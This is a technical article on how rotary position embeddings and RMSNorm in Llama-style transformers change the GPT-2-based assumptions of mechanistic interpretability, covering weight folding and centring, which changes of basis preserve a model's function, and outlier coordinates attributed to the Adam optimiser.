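# Rotary Position Embeddings and RMSNorm: What They Change in Transformer Interpretability

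## The GPT-2 design and what it lets an analyst assume

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's weights and internal activations to work out how it computes those scores. They developed much of their toolkit on GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019, and especially on the smallest, GPT-2 small.

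Most current open-weight models differ from GPT-2 in two components. GPT-2 represents word order by adding a learned vector for each position to the model's input, while newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate certain vectors inside the attention layers. GPT-2 also rescales activations with layer normalisation (LayerNorm), where newer models use a simpler operation called RMSNorm. Designers made both changes to improve training and speed, but the changes also alter equations that interpretability methods rely on.

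### The parts of a decoder model

At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts from the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry. Each layer reads from the stream by linear projection and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

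Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes three short vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of their length, is the attention score. A softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to 1, with later positions masked out. The head then averages the values with those weights and maps the result back to the full width of the stream. With vectors as columns, and normalisation and biases left out:

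$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query and key weights affect a head's output only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK matrix, and the value and output weights only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV matrix. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes from there. In GPT-2 small, each is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Elhage and colleagues made heavy use of this separation. If an analyst records an attention-only model's attention weights and holds them fixed, the rest of the model becomes a linear function of its input tokens.

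MLP layers sit between attention layers and work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting coordinates (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

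A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so after one "Dursley" in a text, a second "D" makes "urs" more likely. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head's key at position $j$ therefore carries the identity of token $j-1$, and a query carrying the current token matches that key when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended in this way.

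### One GPT-2 block and one Llama-style block

A GPT-2 block is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, put a LayerNorm at the input of each and one more after the final block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. One block computes

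$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, \text{LN}_1(x_j) + b_{\text{attn}}$$

$$x_i'' = x_i' + W_{\text{out}}\, \text{GELU}\big(W_{\text{in}}\, \text{LN}_2(x_i') + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where GELU is the nonlinear function and $b_{\text{attn}}$ collects the attention layer's value and output biases. Normalisation acts only on the copy that a layer reads. The stream itself remains a plain sum of everything written so far, and what the first block receives is token embedding plus position vector.

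A Llama-style block keeps this skeleton and changes almost every part that hangs on it. The first block receives the token embedding alone. RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm: it divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and applies a gain, with no mean subtraction and no bias. In every attention layer the model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before taking their dot product. The values stay unrotated. The MLP has a third matrix, which gates the neurons by multiplication:

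$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x\big]$$

The components came from separate papers over a little more than three years. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed that LayerNorm helps training because it rescales its input, and that subtracting the mean is unnecessary. On their test models, RMSNorm performed comparably and cut running time by 7% to 64%. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) names DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla as early adopters. Su and colleagues introduced rotary embeddings in the 2021 RoFormer paper. *Translution* (2025) describes the method as rotating queries and keys directly, with no position vector added at the input. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, then combined RMSNorm and RoPE with the gated MLP in a family of models that Meta released to researchers.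 The combination has remained in use. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls RoPE the most common position scheme for the two main types of attention layer, and the "Llama-style" test model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has RMSNorm before each sub-layer, RoPE, linear layers without biases and the same gated MLP.

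| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12, of dimension 64 | 32, of dimension 128 |
| Keys and values | one set per head | 8 sets, each shared by 4 heads |
| Position scheme | 1,024 learned vectors, added at the input | rotation of queries and keys in every layer |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
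| Biases | in attention, MLP and LayerNorm | none |
| MLP | 2 matrices, 3,072 neurons | 3 matrices, 14,336 neurons |
| Unembedding | tied (the token embedding matrix, transposed) | untied (a matrix of its own) |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 128,256 |

The GPT-2 paper omits the head count, biases and embedding tying, so those details come from OpenAI's released code. Most of the Llama column comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The head dimension, the lack of attention and MLP biases, the exact vocabulary size and the untied unembedding come from the Llama-3.1-8B configuration reproduced in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). That paper's configuration table also shows tied embeddings in the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2, so an analyst has to check each model for tying.

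Grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values, is a third departure from GPT-2, independent of the other two. Each of the 32 heads in a Llama 3 8B layer still has its own QK matrix, but each group of four shares one $W_K$ and one $W_V$. An experiment that alters one key vector therefore affects four heads. *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on the weights of individual heads, notes that isolating a head is more direct in Llama-2-13B, where each query head has its own key-value head.

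### The first-layer attention score in four terms

At the input to GPT-2's first layer the stream is $x_i = e_i + p_i$, the embedding of the token at position $i$ plus the vector for position $i$. Put this into the score formula, with normalisation and biases still left out, and the product multiplies out:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{token–token}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}_{\text{token–position}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{position–token}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j}_{\text{position–position}}$$

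The token–token term is a table with one entry for every pair of vocabulary items, showing which words attend to which. The position–position term is a 1,024 × 1,024 table that an analyst can compute from the weights without running the model. The mixed terms show how the current word affects attention to each position, and how the current position affects attention to each word.

Because the softmax exponentiates the score, the sum becomes a product. For a fixed current token and position, the weight on source $j$ is proportional to one factor that depends only on which token sits there and another that depends only on where it sits. Take some invented numbers, already divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, for a head choosing between the token one back and the token two back:

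| Source | token–token | token–position | position–token | position–position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one back | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| two back | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The nearer token gets $e^{1.4} \approx 4$ times the weight of the other. The terms that depend on source position raise its score by 2.5 relative to the other token's, and the terms that depend on the source token lower it by 1.1. If the two source tokens swapped places, the token terms would raise the nearer token's relative score instead, so the gap would grow to 3.6 and the ratio to about 37. This is therefore a previous-token head, and it would give the previous token more weight for any pair of words whose token terms differ by less than 2.5, which an analyst could not tell from the attention pattern of one sentence.

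A position–position term can favour a fixed distance if the position vectors contain sinusoids. Suppose two coordinates of $p_i$ are $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. If $W_{QK}$ rotates that pair by the angle $\omega$, its contribution to the score is $\cos(\omega(i-j-1))$, which peaks at $j = i-1$. The model has to learn this rotation. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to explain how a head can attend to a relative position in a model with sinusoidal position vectors.

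LayerNorm and the biases complicate the split but don't prevent it. An analyst can fold the gain and the mean subtraction into $e$ and $p$, but the standard deviations at $i$ and $j$ still divide all four terms, and the one at $j$ depends jointly on token and position. The product of two factors therefore holds only with a frozen scale, where the analyst treats the standard deviation at $j$ as a constant. Query and key biases add some terms that are equal for every source, which the softmax cancels, and one that varies with the source, which splits into a token part and a position part.

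In later layers the stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. If it has $n$ components on each of the query and key sides, the attention score has $n^2$ terms. Most of them are negligible in practice if the circuit is simple. For an induction head, the term that matters pairs the current token's embedding on the query side with a previous-token head's output on the key side.

### Five working assumptions

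Analyses of GPT-2 lean on five properties of the design, often without stating them.

1. Position is a vector in the stream. An analyst can subtract it, project onto it, or trace which heads read it, exactly as for a word's embedding.

2. One fixed matrix per head gives its scores. Up to bias terms, $W_{QK}$ holds everything the head can do with a given pair of normalised stream vectors, whatever the distance between them.

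3. Normalisation can be folded away up to a scale. Its learned gain and bias move into the next weight matrix, and only a division by one number per position remains.

4. The stream has no preferred axes. Coordinate 217 means nothing by itself, so the units of analysis are directions and subspaces.

5. Logits are a sum of contributions. The final stream is a sum, the unembedding is linear, and so each logit splits into one part for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this decomposition out for a full transformer and point to its use in finding the components responsible for a prediction, a technique known as direct logit attribution.

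The fifth assumption depends on the third. A final LayerNorm sits between the residual stream and the unembedding, and unless its scale is frozen, each part's contribution to the logit depends on the other parts.

### What the 2021 framework set aside

These assumptions draw much of their authority from Elhage and colleagues, who made narrower claims. They studied attention-only models with at most two layers, not GPT-2. They called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness, since these hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the share is about 81% of each layer's weights, based on the dimensions in the table above, which give about 176 million for the MLP and 42 million for attention. They also left out biases, because a residual stream coordinate fixed at 1 can imitate them. That omission matters less for Llama-style models, which have no biases.

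"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" ignores layer normalisation in its main text and justifies this in an appendix. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map that zeroes out one dimension, and the gain and bias are also fixed, so all of these can be merged into neighbouring weights. The remaining step multiplies the vector by a scalar, which commutes with the other operations along a path through the network. The paper treats this scalar as a variable reweighting of paths, which makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare. For the first layer, it suggests normalising every vector of the embedding matrix in advance, after which the operation can be ignored. This works in the paper's models because the first layer's input depends only on the token. In GPT-2 the input also contains a position vector, so the same table would need 50,257 × 1,024 entries, or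 about 51 million. The shortcut works again in Llama-style models because rotary embeddings apply position inside attention instead of adding it to the input.

Later work supports the suggestion that GPT-2 doesn't need LayerNorm. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in validation loss, 0.03 for the largest. But fine-tuning produces a different model, so an analyst who wants to explain the original must still account for LayerNorm's divisor. The experiments also covered only LayerNorm in GPT-2, not RMSNorm models.

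"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" argues that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture encourages features to line up with single coordinates. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs. Strictly, this argument requires leaving out LayerNorm, as the paper does, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction of the all-ones vector. The paper also treats queries and keys as having no privileged basis. This no longer holds with rotary embeddings, which rotate coordinates in fixed pairs, each at its own speed.

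"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" handles position differently from GPT-2. Its toy models add sinusoidal vectors to the stream's contents immediately before the query and key matrices, so position affects where a head attends but never enters the stream. The paper notes that rotary attention shares this property, which makes the toy models closer to Llama than to GPT-2 in this respect. They are closer to GPT-2 in how they compute attention scores, because the position vectors still pass through one fixed $W_{QK}$ and the four-term split applies with the stream in place of the token embedding. A technical note in the paper gives this as an advantage over rotary attention, which it describes as having "distorted QK matrices".

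Keeping position out of the residual stream also rules out a family of circuits called pointer arithmetic, in which heads use position vectors like addresses. GPT-2 could form an induction head this way without a previous-token head. One head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position vector, which a head in a later layer uses to attend to the position right after that occurrence. A Llama-style model has no ready-made position vectors at its input for the first head to copy.

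## What RMSNorm computes, how its weights fold, and which bases are equivalent

The formulas for LayerNorm and RMSNorm differ mainly in one subtraction. Take a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$, a learned gain $g$ and, for LayerNorm only, a learned bias $b$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}} + b, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

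Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The calculations below leave $\epsilon$ out.

The mean $\mu$ is the dot product of $x$ with $\mathbf{1}$, divided by $d$, so $\mu\mathbf{1}$ is the component of $x$ along the uniform direction. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, use this to describe LayerNorm geometrically. Before its gain and bias are applied, LayerNorm removes this component and scales what remains to length $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm scales $x$ to the same length without removing the component, so its outputs, unlike LayerNorm's, are not confined to the $(d-1)$-dimensional space at right angles to the uniform direction.

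An example with four coordinates, gain 1 and no bias shows the difference. The second row adds 2 to every coordinate of the first.

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | LayerNorm output | Root mean square | RMSNorm output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) | 1.73 | (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58) |
| (5, 3, 3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) | 3.32 | (1.51, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30) |

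LayerNorm's output stays the same because subtracting the mean cancels the shift, but RMSNorm's output changes in every coordinate. The last coordinate switches sign, and the gap between the first and the last shrinks from 2.31 to 1.21. So in an RMSNorm model, later layers can read a component along the uniform direction, and that component also enlarges the divisor, which shrinks everything else in the vector.

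LayerNorm discards two numbers per vector, the mean and the standard deviation, while RMSNorm discards only the length. Gupta and colleagues point out that LayerNorm's gain and bias can't restore the discarded numbers, which differ between vectors, because the gain and bias are the same for every vector.

### Folding the gain and the bias

Folding works because every normalisation layer in both designs feeds only linear maps: the query, key and value matrices, the MLP's input matrix (both $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ in a Llama-style block) or the unembedding. For a linear map with weights $W$ and bias $c$ that follows a LayerNorm with standard deviation $\sigma$,

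$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + c = \big(W\,\text{diag}(g)\big)\,\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \big(c + Wb\big)$$

The analyst first adds $Wb$ to the map's own bias, using the original $W$, and then multiplies column $k$ of $W$ by the gain $g_k$. The remaining normalisation layer has no learned parameters. RMSNorm has no $b$, so it needs only the second step, which replaces $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(g)$.

For example, folding the gains (0.5, 1, 2, 1) into the weight row (1, 1, 0, 2) gives (0.5, 1, 0, 2). Dividing the input (3, 1, 1, −1) by its RMS and then applying the folded row gives 0.29. Applying the gains and then the original row to the same normalized input also gives 0.29.

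Llama 3 8B has 65 gain vectors to fold, two for each of its 32 layers and one before the unembedding. Folding changes the matrices that read from the residual stream but leaves the stream unchanged. If a model ties its embeddings, as GPT-2 does, the folded model needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because only the unembedding absorbs the final gain.

The gains are often far from 1, so an analysis that skips folding can misjudge the size of a layer's input. Without its gain, every normalised vector in Llama-3-8B would have length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. An earlier preprint under the same title, by Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), reports an average length of 29.5 after the first normalisation layer of a block. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, a LayerNorm model, the gain and bias reduce the length from 45.3 to 6.7. The preprint calls this effect on length marginal, but its own figures contradict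 that.

The released code for the first three generations of Google's Gemma models stores each RMSNorm gain as its difference from 1 and multiplies by $1 + w$. A script that folds $w$ instead of $1 + w$ therefore produces the wrong weights. If $w$ is 0.2, the gain is 1.2, and the folded column is six times too small. If $w$ is 0, folding it erases a coordinate that the model passes through unchanged, and if $w$ is −0.1, folding it flips the sign of a coordinate that the model multiplies by 0.9. Comparing the logits before and after folding on a few prompts catches the mistake.

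### Centring is exact for LayerNorm and wrong for RMSNorm

Preprocessing for GPT-2 usually also centres the weights, which means removing their component along the uniform direction. For a matrix that reads from the stream, analysts subtract each row's mean from that row. For a matrix that writes to the stream, they subtract the mean from each vector it can write, so its output always has mean zero.

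Centring a reading matrix is harmless after LayerNorm because the normalised vector has no uniform component to read. After RMSNorm it does. The folded row from above, applied to the two normalised versions of (3, 1, 1, −1), gives:

| Row | On the LayerNorm output | On the RMSNorm output |
|---|---|---|
| folded: (0.5, 1, 0, 2) | −2.12 | 0.29 |
| folded and centred: (−0.375, 0.125, −0.875, 1.125) | −2.12 | −1.73 |

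Centring the writing matrices is exact for LayerNorm for a related reason. Adding any multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ to the stream leaves every LayerNorm output the same, and every layer normalises the stream before using it. The uniform component of a head's output, an MLP's output or an embedding therefore doesn't affect what any layer computes. In an RMSNorm model, centring would replace (3, 1, 1, −1) with (2, 0, 0, −2), and RMSNorm would return (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) instead of (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58). Centring removes the uniform part and makes the rest about 22% too large, because the divisor falls from 1.73 to 1.41.

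Since centring is exact for LayerNorm, an analyst can turn any GPT-2-style model into an RMSNorm model that computes the same function. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, give the procedure:

1. Centre the input to the first block. In GPT-2 this means centring every token embedding and every position vector.
2. Centre the output weights and output bias of every attention and MLP layer. For a layer that computes $Ay + b$, replace $A$ with $A - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top A$ and subtract from $b$ its mean.
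3. Replace every LayerNorm with RMSNorm.

After the first two steps, the stream has mean zero everywhere because it is a sum of vectors with mean zero. The standard deviation of a mean-zero vector equals its root mean square, so the third step changes nothing. The procedure needs no retraining, and Jiang and colleagues report that it reduces running time by 1% to 10%. They also show that one coordinate of the stream is redundant. For example, the last entry of (2, 0, 0, −2) is minus the sum of the others, so a model can drop it and recompute it inside the normalisation. GPT-2 small, whose stream has width 768, therefore has 767 usable dimensions.

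An RMSNorm model can't, in general, be converted back to a LayerNorm model of the same width. The converted GPT-2 is a special case because its weights keep the uniform component of the residual stream at zero, and Jiang and colleagues distinguish it from models such as LLaMA for this reason. LLaMA's weights have no such constraint, so its stream can use all $d$ dimensions, and a LayerNorm model would need width $d+1$ to imitate it.

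TransformerLens (2025), a Python library for reading and editing the activations of language models, takes account of the difference. Its loading function has a `fold_ln` option and a `center_writing_weights` option, both on by default. The source code as of January 2025 treats the two designs as follows:

| Step | LayerNorm model | RMSNorm model |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the gains | yes | yes |
| Fold the normalisation biases | yes | no, there are none |
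| Centre the reading matrices | yes | no |
| Centre the writing matrices | yes | no, with a warning in the log |

Loading a Llama model with the default options therefore gives a correctly folded model and a warning that the writing weights can't be centred. For mixture-of-experts models, which choose between several MLPs for each token, TransformerLens skips folding, so the gains remain separate even with `fold_ln` on. Researchers who port a GPT-2 preprocessing script by hand don't have these safeguards.

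### The uniform direction in trained models

If the streams of RMSNorm models had almost no uniform component, centring might still be a good approximation. Gupta and colleagues measured this component in seven decoder models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm. They ran each model on one million tokens of Wikipedia text, saved the vectors before and after every normalisation layer, and computed the angle between each vector and the uniform direction. The cosine of this angle equals the mean of the vector's coordinates divided by their root mean square, so the angle shows how much LayerNorm would remove, which is nothing at 90 degrees.

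The tables in the Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli preprint give these values for the vectors before normalisation, averaged over all layers:

| Model | Normalisation | Angle to the uniform direction (degrees) | Mean length | Largest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48 ± 3.20 | 237 | 7,186 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63 ± 1.84 | 812 | 5,962 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88 ± 1.84 | 78 | 1,374 |
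| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74 ± 1.68 | 111 | 4,758 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27 ± 1.58 | 216 | 3,119 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.47 ± 0.15 | 44 | 3,288 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.01 ± 0.15 | 12 | 549 |

In six of the seven models, the angle is within about 1.3 degrees of 90 degrees. The exception is GPT-2 XL, whose angle of 101.5 degrees corresponds to a mean of about −0.2 times the root mean square, or 4% of the vector's squared length. LayerNorm removes the mean before any layer uses it, so it never affects GPT-2 XL's output.

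The vectors grow longer with depth under both norms, as each layer adds its output to the stream. The growth is steepest in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Normalisation brings the vectors to a similar length before they enter each layer, reducing the spread in length by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

The published version adds a training experiment. Gupta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm. The average angle was about 90 degrees at every checkpoint with both methods. The average angle to two randomly chosen vectors was also 90 degrees. They conclude that mean subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm.

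That is a reasonable argument for a designer choosing a normalisation layer, and it agrees with Zhang and Sennrich's finding that models perform comparably without the subtraction. But it doesn't justify centring the weights of a trained RMSNorm model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, which is why the random vectors gave the same result. If near-orthogonality made a direction safe to delete, nearly every direction would be safe to delete. The measurement shows that the uniform direction is ordinary, so an RMSNorm model may store information there as in any other direction.

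A small component along the uniform direction can also matter to a layer whose weights align with it. The average angle to that direction in Llama-2-7B is 89.47 degrees, which gives a normalised vector a mean of about 0.009. Suppose a neuron's 4,096 folded input weights average 0.01 and so sum to about 41. The uniform direction then contributes about 0.38 to the neuron's input. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the rest of the input is typically about 1.3 in size, and centring would remove a noticeable part of the total.

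The averages describe the whole stream, but centring acts on each component's output. Two heads could write large uniform components of opposite sign that cancel in the sum, and an analyst who centred their outputs would then misjudge both heads. A million-token average also reveals little about rare vectors. The longest vector in Llama-3-8B is 45 times the mean length, and the table doesn't give its direction. Centring is algebraically exact for every token with LayerNorm, but with RMSNorm it is an approximation that an analyst would have to test on the model and inputs in question.

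### Which changes of basis preserve the function

The uniform direction also determines how freely an analyst can change the stream's basis. The 2021 framework's argument that the stream can be rotated freely left out normalisation. With normalisation included, which rotations are allowed depends on the type of normalisation layer and on whether its gains are folded.

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Suppose we replace every stream vector $x$ with $Qx$, every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $QW$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WQ^\top$. Addition in the stream is preserved because $Qx + Qy = Q(x+y)$, and the matrices that read from the stream produce the same outputs as before because $WQ^\top Qx = Wx$. For the whole model to be equivalent, the normalisation layer between the stream and each reading matrix must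 also give the same result whether it acts before or after $Q$.

RMSNorm without a gain passes for every $Q$, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length and the length is all that RMSNorm uses. With a gain, the rotated model needs a gain vector of its own that does the same job, and one exists only if $Q\,\text{diag}(g)\,Q^\top$ is again a diagonal matrix. Take two coordinates with gains 1 and 2 and rotate them by 45 degrees:

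$$Q\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}Q^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries mix the coordinates, which per-coordinate multipliers cannot do. If the gains are all different, the only matrices that produce no off-diagonal entries are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and may flip their signs. Each gain moves with its coordinate but keeps its sign, because the vector it multiplies already includes any sign flip.

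With LayerNorm, $Q$ must also preserve the mean subtraction. Reordering coordinates does this because the mean stays the same, and so does flipping every sign, if the bias flips too. Flipping a single sign doesn't. For example, flipping the second coordinate of (3, 1, 1, −1) changes the mean from 1 to 0.5, and the output becomes (1.51, −0.90, 0.30, −0.90), although the second and third coordinates of the original output were zero. With RMSNorm, the same flip changes only the sign of the second output coordinate.

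| Form of the model | Changes of basis that preserve the function | Number of them |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm with its gains | permutations, with one sign for all coordinates | $2 \cdot d!$ |
| RMSNorm with its gains | permutations, with a separate sign for each coordinate | $2^d \cdot d!$ |
| RMSNorm with gains folded | all rotations and reflections | infinitely many |

The last row follows because folding removes the gain condition. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved this result and used it to compress models. It rotates the stream to align its coordinates with its principal components, the directions in which its vectors vary most, and then deletes the coordinates that vary least. Only the deletion is an approximation, since the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged. This method removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of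 its performance on zero-shot tasks. *SliceGPT* first converts LayerNorm models to RMSNorm, much as described above. *QuaRot* (2024) also folds the gains and then rotates the stream, but does so to prepare models for low-precision arithmetic. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) restates the result for more recent compression work.

The second and third rows can describe the same model, since folding doesn't alter what the model computes. The gains tie only the stored weights, not the function, to particular axes. A Llama-style model with folded gains therefore satisfies the assumption of no preferred axes more cleanly than GPT-2, in which the uniform direction stays special until someone centres the weights. Rotary embeddings don't change this, because they act on queries and keys, which are the same before and after the change of basis.

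### Moving neuron sets, steering vectors and adapters between bases

The preprint *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) derives the first two rows of the table and tests their consequences for research artefacts that depend on coordinates. Two models could compute the same function even though coordinate 17 in one is minus coordinate 203 in the other. Tools that align models usually search only over permutations, which suits LayerNorm but misses the sign flips that RMSNorm allows.

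Random permitted changes of basis left the logits of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, within 0.00013 of their original values. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which LayerNorm doesn't permit, shifted logits by up to 105.8. Sweeney also checked whether the gains in real models differ enough for the theorem to apply. In five public RMSNorm models, some coordinates had equal gains within a single layer, but no two had equal gains in every layer.

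The main experiment used a LoRA adapter (a small trained update added to a model's existing weights) that taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Sweeney applied a random signed permutation to the base model, then transferred the adapter to the permuted model in several ways. He repeated the test on TinyLlama-1.1B, with 200 test examples instead of 872.

| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
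|---|---|---|
| Adapter in its original model | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Base model without the adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter moved by the correct permutation, without signs | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter moved by the correct permutation, with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen, omitting the signs made the adapter useless. When half the coordinates have flipped signs, half of the update has the wrong sign. The error in each affected column is twice the column's size, so the expected squared error is twice the squared size of the whole update. Sweeney scrambled the coordinates himself and recorded how, so the experiment confirms the algebra but can't show how often separately trained models differ in this way.

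A steering vector, which an experimenter adds to the stream to change a model's behaviour, must undergo the same change of basis as the stream. If the signs are left out, the vector's large coordinates are still in the right places, but the vector is on average at right angles to the correct direction. In tests on TinyLlama with vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, correctly moved vectors kept their effect to within 0.00003, even though the ten largest coordinates before and after the move had almost no indices in common.

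A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to write a stream vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. If an analyst changes the stream's basis and transforms the encoder and decoder to match, every feature activates exactly as before. The autoencoder's stored weights depend on the basis, but the feature directions they represent do not.

MLP neurons keep their indices and activations under any change of basis in the residual stream, because they come after the matrices that read from the stream. (Reordering them is a separate symmetry, unrelated to normalisation.) The coordinates of the stream, which some papers also call neurons, get new indices and possibly new signs. A list of the ten stream coordinates most involved in refusal is therefore valid for only one set of weights. Sweeney rebuilt such a list for Llama-2 after a change of basis and recovered all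 ten entries once he had mapped the indices back.

For models that have not been scrambled, the results depend on whether they share a base model. Fine-tuned or further-trained versions of one base model kept 96.2% to 100% of their coordinates in place with the same sign. Moving an adapter from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to the base model gave an accuracy of 0.844 without conversion and 0.842 with a fitted signed permutation. Copying indices directly is therefore the sensible default for most work on models that share a base.

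Separately pretrained models are much harder to match. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sweeney's fitted signed permutation predicted one model's held-out activations from the other's worse than a constant guess. A dense rotation explained about 15% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained about 47%. In a comparison of the 0.5-billion-parameter versions, only 28 of 896 coordinates had the same partner across different kinds of text, and ten of those pairs had opposite signs. When Sweeney pushed both coordinates in a pair, the resulting logit changes had a correlation of 0.185 when the sign was accounted for and −0.010 when it was ignored. The signs therefore reflect a real relationship, but even the best-matched coordinates have only loosely similar effects on the logits.

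### Trained models still favour some axes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that a few fixed coordinates in trained models reach values far outside the range of the rest, whereas the symmetry argument predicts that individual coordinates should look no different from random directions. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as the cause, and provisionally attributed the large values to Adam, the optimiser that most developers use to train transformers.

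Adam keeps running estimates of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and uses them to scale each parameter's update separately. Its updates therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, because estimates made one coordinate at a time don't carry over to a rotated model. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the gradient without this scaling, so rotating the model at the start gives the same training run, rotated.

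A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the explanation on a model with 12 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Training with Adam reproduced the outlier coordinates, while SGD produced no privileged basis. But SGD trains transformers poorly, so weaker training might also explain the difference. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) avoids this problem by keeping Adam and rotating the gradients before Adam computes its running estimates. The resulting models had almost no outliers and far lower kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme coordinates dominate.

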